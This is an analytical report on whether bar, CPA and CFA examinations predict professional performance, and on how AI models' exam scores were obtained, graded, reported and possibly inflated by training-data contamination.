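Wisconsin lets graduates of its two law schools join the bar without taking an examination, under a rule called the diploma privilege. If the examination keeps out dangerous lawyers, Wisconsin should have more of them than states that require it. Markovic tested this in two ways.

One approach was to compare Wisconsin with other states from 2015 to 2017. Clients and others filed 7.4 complaints a year for every 100 lawyers in Wisconsin, against an average of 7.3 across the states with data. Disciplinary authorities charged 0.16 lawyers per 100 in Wisconsin, about half the average of 0.31. This is weak evidence because states handle complaints so differently. For example, Arizona's complaint rate was four times Delaware's, a gap few people would attribute to the quality of the lawyers alone.

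The other comparison is within Wisconsin, where graduates of out-of-state schools still have to take the examination. Lawyers with the diploma privilege made up 62.9% of the in-state bar and accounted for 62.0% of the 666 disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019. Excluding cases of lawyers now practising elsewhere, the diploma-privilege share was 64.0%. Neither figure differs significantly from 62.9%. Markovic also randomly sampled 50 lawyers from each group and found similar levels of experience and kinds of practice.

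The comparison is sensible, but it could easily miss a real effect, because most of the exempt graduates would have passed the exam anyway. Suppose that a tenth of them would never have passed, and that this tenth are twice as likely as other lawyers to face discipline (both figures are invented). Exempt graduates' share of the discipline cases would then rise only from 62.9% to about 65%. With 666 cases, chance alone typically moves the share by about two percentage points, so Markovic's data could hardly distinguish this effect from no effect.

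*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) studies four small states that abolished the diploma privilege in the 1980s. A rule change like this is a better guide to cause and effect. Rozema compared graduates licensed before and after the change, and subtracted the trend over the same years among lawyers in nearby states that had not changed their rules. For the first decade of their careers, lawyers who had passed an examination received public sanctions about as often as those who had not. After 25 years, the requirement had cut the share of lawyers with a public sanction from 5.1% to 3.9%.

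Even that may not be due to the examination. Rozema acknowledges, in the conclusion reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), that the states changed other rules at about the same time. Markovic says all four introduced a separate test on professional ethics, and thinks this test is the more likely cause. Markovic also argues that any effect of the bar examination should appear soon after lawyers take it, not two decades later. This second argument is less convincing, because Anderson and Muller found virtually no discipline in the first ten years of practice in California. An examination may therefore have little to prevent until later.

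In 2020, California lowered its passing score from 1440 to 1390, admitting people who would have failed under the old rule. The state bar could test Anderson and Muller's predictions with actual scores by comparing these lawyers' disciplinary records with those of lawyers who scored just above 1440. Because discipline usually comes years after admission, this comparison probably won't give an answer until the 2030s.

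The studies suggest that bar scores have a weak positive relationship with how well lawyers perform, and that the examination by itself keeps out few lawyers who would later face discipline. One reason is that candidates have already completed law school, and the examination retests much of what they showed there. In a New York study that Markovic cites, law school grades, adjusted for the selectivity of the school, have a correlation of 0.68 with bar scores.

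A model has no transcript, so its bar score may reveal more about its legal knowledge than a graduate's score does. But if scores predict so little among lawyers, trust in lawyers must rest largely on other things, such as the degree, the supervision of junior lawyers and the threat of losing a licence. This makes it much harder to argue that consistency requires giving both scores the same weight.

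### Stronger evidence from medicine

The evidence that licensing examinations predict performance is better in medicine than in law. Researchers have matched doctors' licensing scores with hospital records and found that patients of higher-scoring doctors were somewhat less likely to die in hospital. Such deaths are a harm that licensing is meant to prevent, and they do not depend on a supervisor's opinion of the doctor. The records also show how ill each patient was on arrival, so researchers can compare similar cases. However, the data still exclude candidates who never passed. High scorers may also work in better hospitals, so the knowledge the examination tests may not be what saved the patients.

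## Do accounting and finance examinations predict how professionals perform?

No public study appears to link scores on the American CPA examination to the quality of accountants' later work. In a 2019 draft quoted in UWorld's *CPA Exam Shifts Focus to Technical Skill Set*, AICPA bases its interpretation of the scores on content evidence from its practice analysis, much as NCBE does for the bar examination. Some American research treats the score as the result to explain. For example, *Do Grades Earned in Accounting Courses Predict Performance on Related Sections* (2021) finds that business school students with better grades in related courses scored higher on every section. Course grades and examination scores are therefore consistent as measures of accounting knowledge, but this does not show that either identifies good accountants.

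The nearest evidence comes from auditors' pay in Finland and Sweden, the recommendations of stock analysts, and misconduct among American investment advisers.

### How AICPA validates the CPA examination

Until the end of 2023, every CPA candidate took the same four exam sections. In January 2024 the AICPA dropped Business Environment and Concepts, moved most of its content to other sections, and let candidates choose a Discipline section instead. The Discipline sections also added new material, such as data security and personal financial planning.

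AICPA's *Maintaining the Relevance of the Uniform CPA Examination®* (2022) describes the practice analysis behind these changes. AICPA began the analysis in mid-2020 with surveys, interviews and focus groups. It published a draft in July 2022 and received 43 letters containing more than 300 comments. The final blueprints list the tasks that questions may cover. AICPA removed the direct method of preparing a cash flow statement from the list because accountants rarely use it, and added the task of choosing a sampling method that suits the purpose of an audit procedure.

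Some of the listed tasks are close to real work, such as preparing a cash flow statement from supporting documents or testing transactions in detail for possible misstatements. Task-based simulations suit these tasks better than multiple-choice questions do. *CPA Evolution and the CPA Exam* (Maslott and Taylor, 2025) reports that candidates also find the simulations harder, especially in the two financial reporting sections. But when a simulation supplies the documents, the candidate does not have to work out which ones to ask for, or whether the client's staff are telling the truth.

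To set passing scores for the new sections, AICPA planned six panels of CPAs, one for each section, and looked for members who had held a licence for at least two years and had recently supervised beginners, according to Idaho DOPL's *NASBA/AIPCA Looking for Interested Parties to set the CPA Passing Scores* (2023), a state licensing agency's call for volunteers. The panels made recommendations to AICPA's Board of Examiners, which set the scores. AICPA explains that the Board first analysed how candidates had done in the opening quarter, so people who took a Core section in January 2024 had to wait until June for their results.

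The CPA Examination Review Board (2024), which checks the examination for the state boards that issue licences, calls the methods sound and long established but does not name them. O'Reilly's *Examination Grading* reports that, for the earlier computer-based examination, panels read candidates' actual answers and judged which were good enough for a qualified beginner. That approach would suit models better than the modified Angoff method, because a panel could judge the model's own answers.

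AICPA sets no quota for passes. In the first results, from early 2024, 82% of candidates passed Tax Compliance and Planning and 43% passed Business Analysis and Reporting. NCACPA's *Accounting Profession Update* (2024), a presentation for accountants, attributes the higher tax pass rate to candidates who had already done well on the Core tax section and probably worked in tax. This is plausible, and it means a pass rate is a poor guide to a section's difficulty.

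According to Maslott and Taylor's preliminary figures, the pass rate for Business Analysis and Reporting rose from 34% in the last quarter of 2024 to 38% in the first quarter of 2025 and the mid-40s in the second. They say that candidates, schools and review courses were still adjusting to questions that require more analysis. If that explains the rise, candidates were preparing better for the examination, and it is unclear whether this made them better accountants.

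The CPA Examination Review Board (2025) found no reason for the states to stop relying on the examination. Its framework covers 12 components of good test development, including the practice analysis, scoring, passing scores and security, but none of them checks how people perform after they pass. The Board is also not entirely independent. It is a committee of the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy, which is a party to the contract for running the examination, and its psychometric consultant, Suzanne Lane, once chaired AICPA's psychometric oversight committee. These ties are no reason to reject its findings about scoring or security, but a fully outside review would carry more weight.

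### Selection, learning and signalling

If people with a credential have more successful careers than people without it, the examination may have selected people who were already more able, or studying for it may have taught them something useful. Or the credential may have signalled ability to employers, who then gave its holders better pay and more important clients, whether or not their work was better. Gus De Franco and Yibin Zhou named the last two explanations, learning (which economists call human capital) and signalling, in the subtitle of their 2009 study of analysts with the CFA charter.

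The timing of any improvement can help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | When the person's work is better | When pay should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before studying begins | When the employer notices the ability |
| Learning | During and after study | When the employer notices the improvement |
| Signalling | Possibly never | When the result becomes known |

Another good test would compare people who barely passed with people who barely failed. Both groups have studied the same material and have nearly the same ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the credential. The Finnish and Swedish studies of auditors cannot make this comparison because they include only people who passed.

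### Auditors' scores and careers

Fredriksson, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *Is professional exam performance associated with career success for Big 4 auditors?*, collected the scores on Finland's licensing examination of 476 auditors at the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They obtained the auditors' incomes for 2003 to 2016 from the tax authorities and used public registers to identify whose accounts each had audited. They divided the scores into nine bands and controlled for experience, language group and whether the auditor had needed more than one attempt. The table shows the change associated with a score one band higher.

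| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | +6% | +1% |
| Odds of being a partner | +16% | +3% |
| Total assets of the auditor's clients | +7% | −5% |
| Odds of auditing a listed company | +23% | −8% |

For men, a score one standard deviation higher (about two bands) went with log pay about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Fredriksson and colleagues also report a larger total effect for men, nearly 10% per band, from a model that adds the effects of promotion and bigger clients. That figure is probably too high because they treat a coefficient from a yes-or-no model of promotion as a change in probability. Correcting this brings the total back to about 6 or 7%.

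The pattern is also less regular than the averages suggest. Auditors in the second-lowest band were partners in 56% of the years studied, compared with 47% for those in the top band. More than half of the 25 auditors in the top band needed more than one attempt, and the study used only their latest score. Their high scores may therefore reflect extra study as much as talent.

None of the study's eight outcomes measures audit quality. This matters because pay and promotion seem to depend heavily on how firms treat people, not only on competence. Women scored about as well as men, but high-scoring women gained less than high-scoring men. If firms simply rewarded the competence behind the scores, the two groups should have gained equally. Fredriksson and colleagues cite earlier research in which women at these firms did better audits but were still less likely to become partners.

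*CPA exam score and auditors' salaries*, by Ortín-Ángel, Sundgren and Millán, followed 643 auditors in Sweden from three years before their exam results were published until two years after. Candidates must work at an audit firm for at least three years before taking the national examination, so their employers already knew them well. Yet auditors with higher scores earned no more before the results were published. Each extra point was associated with about 0.4 to 0.5% more pay in the year of publication and about 0.7 to 0.8% more in the next two years. In those two years, a score one standard deviation higher, or about four points, was therefore associated with roughly 3% more pay. Auditors who had only just passed got no unusual pay rise.

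Ortín-Ángel and colleagues conclude that the examination reveals competence that employers could not see. If so, even supervisors who worked with these auditors had not noticed which of them knew more, which is surprising if the tested knowledge matters much in everyday work. Employers may instead have noticed but had no need to pay for that competence until the auditors could show rival firms proof of it. A third possibility, which Ortín-Ángel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tested skills matter more once an auditor is licensed to carry out statutory audits. The data fit all three explanations. The change at publication was also small, and the difference between that year and the year before is significant only at the 10% level.

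A rule change in China bears more directly on audit quality, although it concerns credentials rather than exam scores. China required the same four firms to ensure that, by the end of 2017, at least 80% of their partners there held the Chinese accounting qualification. Many senior partners had held foreign qualifications. Audit quality did not fall widely, according to a summary by Costa on Bocconi University's website. This suggests that the choice of qualification made little difference, but it does not show what would happen if partners held none.

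### Analysts with the CFA charter

Researchers can measure stock analysts' work more directly, by comparing their forecasts and recommendations with what later happened. In *The Earnings Forecast Accuracy of Financial Analysts Who are CFA Charterholders*, Fortin and Michelson (2006) report results that support their expectation that charterholders forecast company earnings more accurately than other analysts. They expected this because of the charter's demanding examinations, required work experience and code of ethics. A simple comparison of analysts with and without the charter cannot show which of these matters, or whether better analysts are just more likely to enrol.

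In *Sell-Side Financial Analysts and the CFA® Program*, Kang, Li and Su (2018) found that the recommendations of analysts who completed the programme improved between 1993 and 2015, as did their chances of being on the All-America Research Team, a ranking by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. They credit the programme's curriculum, which would make the improvement an effect of learning.

Improvement in the same people is better evidence of learning than a gap between two groups, which could exist because charterholders were always better. But analysts also gain experience during the years they spend studying, and a researcher has to separate the effects of studying and experience. The ranking is weaker evidence than the recommendations, because investors vote on it and the charter itself may impress them. The study appeared in CFA Institute's own journal, and one of its authors holds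 the charter, according to the institute's *Assessing the Worth of the CFA® Program (Summary)* (2018). The findings may still be right, but a replication by people with no connection to the institute would be useful.

An investment professional's account in *Signaling with the CFA* shows how signalling can work without any learning. Most of the examination topics were irrelevant to the writer's job, but the writer decided to continue because colleagues with the charter held a disproportionate share of the management positions. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but if many candidates think the same way, charterholders' promotions are weak evidence that the examinations identify good investors.

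### Ethics questions and advisers' misconduct

The strongest causal evidence in these studies concerns conduct. In 2010, an American qualification examination for investment advisers replaced some of its rules and ethics coverage with technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (*Can ethics be taught?*, 2020) used this change to compare advisers who had passed different versions. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

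Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. Those who had passed an earlier version of the exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the later version. If 40 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the later version committed misconduct (an invented figure), about 30 in every 1,000 who passed the earlier version would.

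Comparing advisers at the same employer and location rules out many other explanations, such as a firm that encourages bad behaviour or a town with many vulnerable clients. Some differences remain, because the advisers who took the earlier version also entered the profession earlier. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the extra coverage changed what advisers considered acceptable, and did not merely make them aware of particular rules or select different people. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder.

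Researchers have also studied the education requirement for CPAs, which American states raised from 120 to 150 semester hours, or roughly from four years of study to five. According to Ortín-Ángel and colleagues, John Barrios found in 2022 that the rule reduced the number of new CPAs and did little to improve their quality. Because the rule changed the schooling and not the examination, this finding is a reason to doubt the value of the fifth year but is not evidence for or against the examination.

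Evidence on whether examination scores predict the quality of everyday work is weaker for accountants than for lawyers. The Nevada study compared lawyers' individual scores with ratings of their work, and no public study has done the same for CPAs. Evidence on conduct is stronger in finance than in law because it comes from a change in one examination's content. Such a change is a better guide to whether an examination affects conduct than differences in discipline between lawyers with high and low bar scores.

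### Which effects could apply to a model

Taking an examination does not change a trained model, because the numbers it uses to produce answers stay fixed during the test. A score can therefore help only with selecting models that already have the ability. This works only if models with higher scores also do better accounting or investment work, and a study of Finnish auditors cannot show whether they do.

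Signing up for the CPA examination leads a person to study for months, and some of that knowledge may later help a client. Training a model on accounting material may well improve its work too, but the training comes before the test and would have the same effect if the model never took it. Kang and colleagues found that analysts improved by completing the CFA programme, but that is no reason to expect better recommendations from a model that has merely answered the questions.

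A model's pass can still work as a signal, since it may persuade a firm to buy the model. But sales measure a model's quality no better than salary measures an auditor's. A signal is most informative when weaker candidates find it much harder to get. An auditor who fails may need months more study before trying again, whereas a developer can rerun the test.

The effect on advisers' misconduct is the least likely to carry over to AI models. The extra ethics coverage mattered because people studied it, remembered it and then spent years in jobs where they could lose their reputation. Adding ethics questions to a model's test does not make it study, and the model normally keeps nothing from the session and has no career to protect. Training a model on ethical material might improve its conduct, but that would be a separate experiment. A firm that wants to know whether a model would recommend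 an unsuitable fund for a higher commission has to test it in that situation.

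## How models' examination results were obtained, and which held up

A model cannot register for a professional examination, so whoever tests it must assemble an exam paper, decide what help the model may have and find someone to mark the answers. Several well-known results depend heavily on those decisions.

### GPT-4's bar examination score

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar examination with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Two law professors and two researchers from Casetext, a legal AI company, had run the test. The final version of their paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), reports a score of 297 out of 400.

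The multiple-choice half was a full-length practice paper that NCBE had made from past questions. OpenAI checked its training data and reported that it did not contain the questions. GPT-4 took the paper 18 times, with two sets of instructions and three settings for randomness, and got 75.7% right on average, compared with 68% for the average student on NCBE's practice platform. GPT-4 beat the student average in five of the seven subjects, by 18 percentage points in contracts, but fell below it in torts and constitutional law.

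The six essays and two performance tasks came from the July 2022 examination. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers together, comparing them with good answers that state bars publish. GPT-4 made some clear mistakes, such as on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also get wrong.

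| Part | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75.7% correct | 157 of 200 |
| Essays | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 of 120 |
| Performance tasks | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 of 80 |
| Total | | 297 of 400 |

The written points match a proportional conversion, since 4.2 is 70% of 6, 84 is 70% of 120 and 56 is 70% of 80. Real essay points also depend on how other candidates perform, but the conversion is a reasonable estimate. A mark of 4 out of 6 is usually a pass, and the same two-thirds share of the 200 written points is 133, about half of a typical passing score for the whole exam.

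### From the 90th percentile to the 62nd

NCBE does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Examination. The researchers who tested GPT-4 took their percentiles from a chart for the February 2019 bar examination in Illinois, which then had its own, similar test. The chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objects that February candidates are a weak comparison group, because most of them are repeating the examination after failing in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 for February and 282 for July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

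July sittings include repeaters too, about 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez went on to estimate how first-time candidates score. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8. NCBE scales the written half to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. Martínez then worked out the standard deviation, σ, from the pass rate in New York:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the passing score, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations from the average to the passing score, calculated from the observed failure rate by assuming that scores are normally distributed. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. He uses OpenAI's figure of 298 for GPT-4's total score, one point more than Katz and colleagues report. That score is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below it.

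The last comparison is with people who passed. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common passing score, which leaves 69%. GPT-4 outscored 62% of all first-time candidates, so it outscored 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, but his results section says 45%, and the arithmetic supports the lower figure.)

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written half |
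|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The figure of 15 is rough because Martínez treated everyone who scored below 135 on the written half as having failed, although a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

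Katz and Bommarito rejected an early version of the criticism, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason accounts for the repeat candidates. Martínez's figures are also estimates, but no plausible correction would put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile of first-time candidates, because the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 8 points instead of 35. The final version of the original paper focuses on points and passing scores, and neither its abstract nor its conclusion mentions a percentile.

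### Why the pass survived

Martínez also doubts the essay marks. Official graders follow a detailed guide to each question and first mark 30 practice essays to check that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues relied on published good answers whose marks are unknown, and they knew that a model had written the essays they were marking. Martínez points out that GPT-4 did much worse on other writing tests, such as the essay section of the GRE, a graduate school admission test, where it scored at about the 54th percentile.

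These are good reasons not to rely on the exact essay score. If it was nine points too high, GPT-4 falls from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half. But Katz and colleagues had some safeguards. Outside lawyers who marked samples of the answers gave the same marks or higher, and the answers are online for anyone to mark again.

The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. Martínez ran that part 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. With 157 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed 113 of the 200 written points to pass at 270. It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and tasks, and would have failed only with an average below about 3.4. Martínez accepts that the marking would have to be wildly inaccurate to undermine the pass.

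GPT-4 very probably did pass the bar exam, but it beat nine out of ten candidates only when compared with a group made up largely of people who had already failed. The pass is also the more useful finding for anyone deciding whether to use a model, since lawyers only need to pass the exam.

### Accounting examinations

In the first tests on the CPA examination, the trade publication Accounting Today gave a practice examination to ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, and it failed all four sections. Within weeks, a group of accounting researchers got GPT-4 to pass all four. Steinhardt (2023) gives both sets of scores in *Latest Version of ChatGPT Passed a Practice CPA Exam*.

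| CPA section (before the 2024 redesign) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and Attestation | 46% | 91.5% |
| Business Environment and Concepts | 48% | 85.7% |
| Financial Accounting and Reporting | 35% | 78% |
| Regulation | 39% | 82% |

The table makes GPT-4 look better than it was, because it had help that GPT-3.5 did not. The accounting researchers tested both models on the CPA examination and on those for management accountants, internal auditors and enrolled agents (who represent American taxpayers before the tax authority). They added the help in stages, so the average across all 12 sections shows its effect.

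| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question only | 53.1% |
| GPT-4, question only | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 with ten example questions | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 with the examples, a calculator and web search | 85.1% |

About half of the improvement came from the newer model and half from the added examples and tools. With the question alone, GPT-4 passed five of the 12 sections. With examples, it also passed both management accounting sections, and when tools were added it passed all 12. To use the tools, the model wrote out the steps it needed, called a calculator or search engine, and used the result in its next step. The researchers thought the calculator mattered most, since earlier versions of ChatGPT had often failed at arithmetic, but they added both tools at once and did not measure their effects separately. CPA candidates also have an on-screen calculator, but they cannot search the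 web.

The claim that GPT-4 passed also needs qualifying, because the researchers used only multiple-choice questions without tables or images, mostly from commercial review courses. They left out the task-based simulations, which count for half of the score in most CPA sections. The passing score is 75 on a scale that does not measure percent correct, so GPT-4's 78% in Financial Accounting and Reporting is too close to show whether it would have passed even on the multiple-choice questions.

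Later comparisons have the same gap. One ranked five models using only multiple-choice questions from Becker, a review company. CPA Practice Advisor (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus passed several sections. GPT-4 was especially strong in the new Business Analysis and Reporting section, according to Financial Planning's *Which generative AI model did best on the CPA exam?*. Claude came a close second overall and did best in auditing. Both models did worst, or nearly so, in tax and regulation.

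By October 2025, models were passing simulated CPA and bar examinations "by comfortable margins", according to Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025). The models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably pass the multiple-choice part. A result on a complete exam paper, including the simulations, would be more useful to an accounting firm than a slightly higher score on Becker's questions.

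### The CFA examinations

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) came closer to a complete examination. It reported results for nine models on 980 mock questions from three Level I papers, two Level II papers and three Level III papers. The Level I and II questions came from CFA Institute's own practice material. The Level III questions came from AnalystPrep, a test-preparation company, and half of them required written answers.

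Each model took the papers under two instructions, one to give only the answer and the other to reason step by step first. The table gives both scores for six of the models, with the answer-only score first.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 / 97.0 | 93.2 / 92.0 | 81.8 / 80.3 | 86.6 / 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7 / 96.1 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 84.1 / 86.4 | 78.2 / 82.8 |
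| GPT-5 | 96.1 / 96.7 | 94.3 / 92.6 | 73.5 / 75.0 | 71.8 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.6 / 94.8 | 89.8 / 89.8 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 73.4 / 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 / 90.6 | 71.6 / 73.9 | 63.6 / 68.9 | 62.8 / 66.7 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 / 80.9 | 55.7 / 69.9 | 59.8 / 65.9 | 57.8 / 58.1 |

The record scores are 97.6% on Level I, 94.3% on Level II, and 86.4% (multiple choice) and 92.0% (written) on Level III. Three different models achieved them.

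Patel and colleagues took their passing rules from earlier research and, for Level III, from a preparation website's estimate. Level I required 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic, and Level II required 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. Level III required an average of 63% across the two kinds of question, with no minimum for any topic. Under these rules, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and every model in the table except GPT-4 passed all three levels. GPT-4 failed Level II when it gave only the answer and passed when it reasoned first.

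Most of these models would still have passed with a somewhat stricter overall mark, but some of the passes depend more on the rules for individual topics. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 13 of the 24 ethics questions right at Level II, and two more mistakes there would have failed them. At Level III, GPT-5 got nine of the 12 multiple-choice questions on performance measurement wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also got more than half of them wrong, and all four models would have failed Level III if it had the same topic rule as Level II. Twelve questions are too few to show that these models cannot measure investment performance, but an investment firm might want to test this further.

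At scores this high, mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. One Level I question tests what follows from a theorem by Modigliani and Miller, whose first part is that, without taxes, a company's mix of debt and equity does not change its value. GPT-5 chose the option that any rise in the cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The answer in the key was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt rises. GPT-5's stated reason for rejecting that option was that it belongs to the theorem's second part, which is how textbooks usually present it. Patel and colleagues count this as a model error, but it looks at least as much like a flaw in the question. Gemini 3.0 Pro made only 16 errors on 540 Level I questions when it reasoned step by step, so a handful of disputed keys could account for a fair share of them.

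Charterholders mark the written answers in the real Level III examination. In this study another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked them, using a model answer and a marking guide for each question. Patel and colleagues warn that such graders tend to give long answers higher marks and may miss subtle errors in logic. When Gemini 3.0 Pro reasoned step by step, its written score rose by more than five points while its multiple-choice score fell slightly. Reasoning may have improved the written answers, or o4-mini may have given them higher marks because they were longer.

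The passes would be overturned only if the grader, o4-mini, was badly wrong. GPT-5 scored 75% on multiple choice, so it needed 51% on the written questions to reach the 63% average required to pass, and o4-mini gave it 71.8%. Gemini 3.0 Pro had 46 points to spare. Errors of that size are possible, since a model that marked legal judgments in Poland made larger ones.

### Official examiners and a model mark the same answers

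Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a test of 50 multiple-choice questions, write a judgment in a practice case within two hours and attend an interview. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the first two parts of the 2025 examination after the human candidates had finished.

The conditions were stricter than in any of the tests above. The team had not seen the questions, kept to the official time limits and submitted each model's first answers without corrections. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 30 questions on the multiple-choice test before time ran out, because its provider limits how many requests a user can send. However, the models could search statutes and past rulings, a large advantage over the human candidates, who had to rely on memory.

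The official examining committee marked the judgments. Karp and colleagues then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. A pass required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o's mark for the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
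| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, whereas GPT-4o's marks would have passed them comfortably. Nearly all of the gap came from the 90 points for substance rather than from style. Those points cover the judgment's structure, use of the law, analysis of the facts and logic. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist, real provisions applied to the wrong points and, in GPT-4.1's text, a legal problem that was not in the case. It also admitted that the judgments had looked sound at first glance, and GPT-4o's marks are about what a grader might give after only that first look.

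GPT-4o's marks were too high by 51 points for GPT-4.1, 60 for Claude and 77 for Bielik, an average of about 63. Because the error varied, subtracting the average from each mark does not correct it. The results are 25, 27 and 22, so Bielik's text still looks nearly as good as the others, although the committee thought it unintelligible.

This experiment was small, with three texts on one case and one grading model that was already old when the paper appeared. If the committee knew that models had written the judgments, it may have marked them more harshly than a person's. Newer models would probably do better as both candidates and graders. Three newer models passed the mock Thai bar examination, which examiners marked blind. Short CFA answers with a detailed marking guide are also easier to mark than a whole judgment, so o4-mini's marks are probably more accurate than GPT-4o's.

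But that is a guess, and testing it would not cost much. Patel and colleagues could ask a few charterholders to mark a random sample of the written answers, including some bad ones, without telling them which model wrote each answer. If the charterholders and o4-mini agreed about which answers were good and which would fail, the rest of o4-mini's marks would be much more believable. Agreement on the average mark would not be enough, because a grader can get the average right while giving every answer about the same mark.

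### What a reported result should disclose

GPT-4 scored about 297 on a simulated bar examination with all three parts, taken without tools and with the written questions split up, when two of the researchers marked its answers. That score is a pass in every state that uses the examination and better than roughly six in ten first-time candidates. OpenAI could have fitted these details in a press release, but its shorter account left readers unable to tell which part of the claim was sound.

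GPT-4.1 with the team's best search system answered 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on past papers from the Polish examination, but 74% on the 2025 paper. The new questions may have been harder, or the team may have fitted its system too closely to the past papers, which it had used for development. A model can also score higher on old questions if they were in its training data. A score on past papers is therefore best treated as a likely overestimate until the model has been tested on a new paper.

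When a model has passed only the multiple-choice half of the CPA examination, the report's headline should make that clear. Letting a model use a calculator or a legal database is fair, since a firm would allow them at work. The result then measures the model together with those tools, so a firm that buys the model without them should not expect the same score.

A model's score depends on the instructions it gets and on which attempts are counted. GPT-4 scored 70.9% on the bar's multiple-choice questions when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Those scores put it at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on this part. The Polish team found after the examination that a simpler search system would have scored 84% instead of 74%, and a team free to choose its best run would have reported the higher score. Averaging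 several runs is fairer than choosing the best one, but it can hide inconsistency. In a test of accounting tasks by DualEntry, an accounting software company, Grok 4.7 was right 88.1% of the time but got only 74.3% of the tasks right in all three runs.

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on written Level III questions in a 2024 study and 66.7% in the 2025 study. Patel and colleagues attribute the increase to different questions and a later release of the model. Reports that GPT-4o passed and reports that it failed were both accurate, but they covered different releases and different exam papers.

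Readers need to know whether a person or a model graded the answers, whether the grader knew who had written them, and whether the pass rule was the one the examiners use. If it was not, the report should give scores by topic so that readers can apply another rule.

**Human comparison group.** A percentile means little without the date of the exam and the share of candidates who were retaking it. It can also rise when human candidates do worse. Bloomberg Government notes that their performance on the CPA and CFA examinations declined over the years in which models began to pass them, so the same model score would have ranked at a higher percentile.

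## Have the models already seen the questions?

A report that discloses the instructions, the tools and the grader can still mislead readers if the model's training data included the examination questions. Such contamination can happen without dishonesty, because developers train models on much of the public web, where professional examination questions are easy to find.

### How questions reach the training data

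Examiners publish many of the questions. Korea and Japan release past papers with official answers. Brazil's bar examiners publish commented answers and a table of the marks for each part. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from 105 Brazilian questions. It used only examinations from 2024 because the known training data of the models it tested ended earlier. Models trained since then could have both the questions and the answers in their training data.

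Candidates spread questions further. KMMLU, an older Korean benchmark, came from a website where people post examination questions. Hong and colleagues found that 1.88% of its material matched text in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages. They also found a 5.46% overlap between KMMLU's training and test questions.

Preparation courses recycle their material, so the questions in an examination may be older than its date suggests. The Japanese bar school LEC reuses questions from two years earlier in its 2026 mock examinations, updated for changes in the law, according to its notice *CBT全国公開模試*. Official examinations can contain older questions too. Of the 200 multiple-choice questions on California's February 2025 bar examination, 54 came from the state's examination for first-year law students and 117 from the preparation company Kaplan, according to the California State Auditor's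 *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026).

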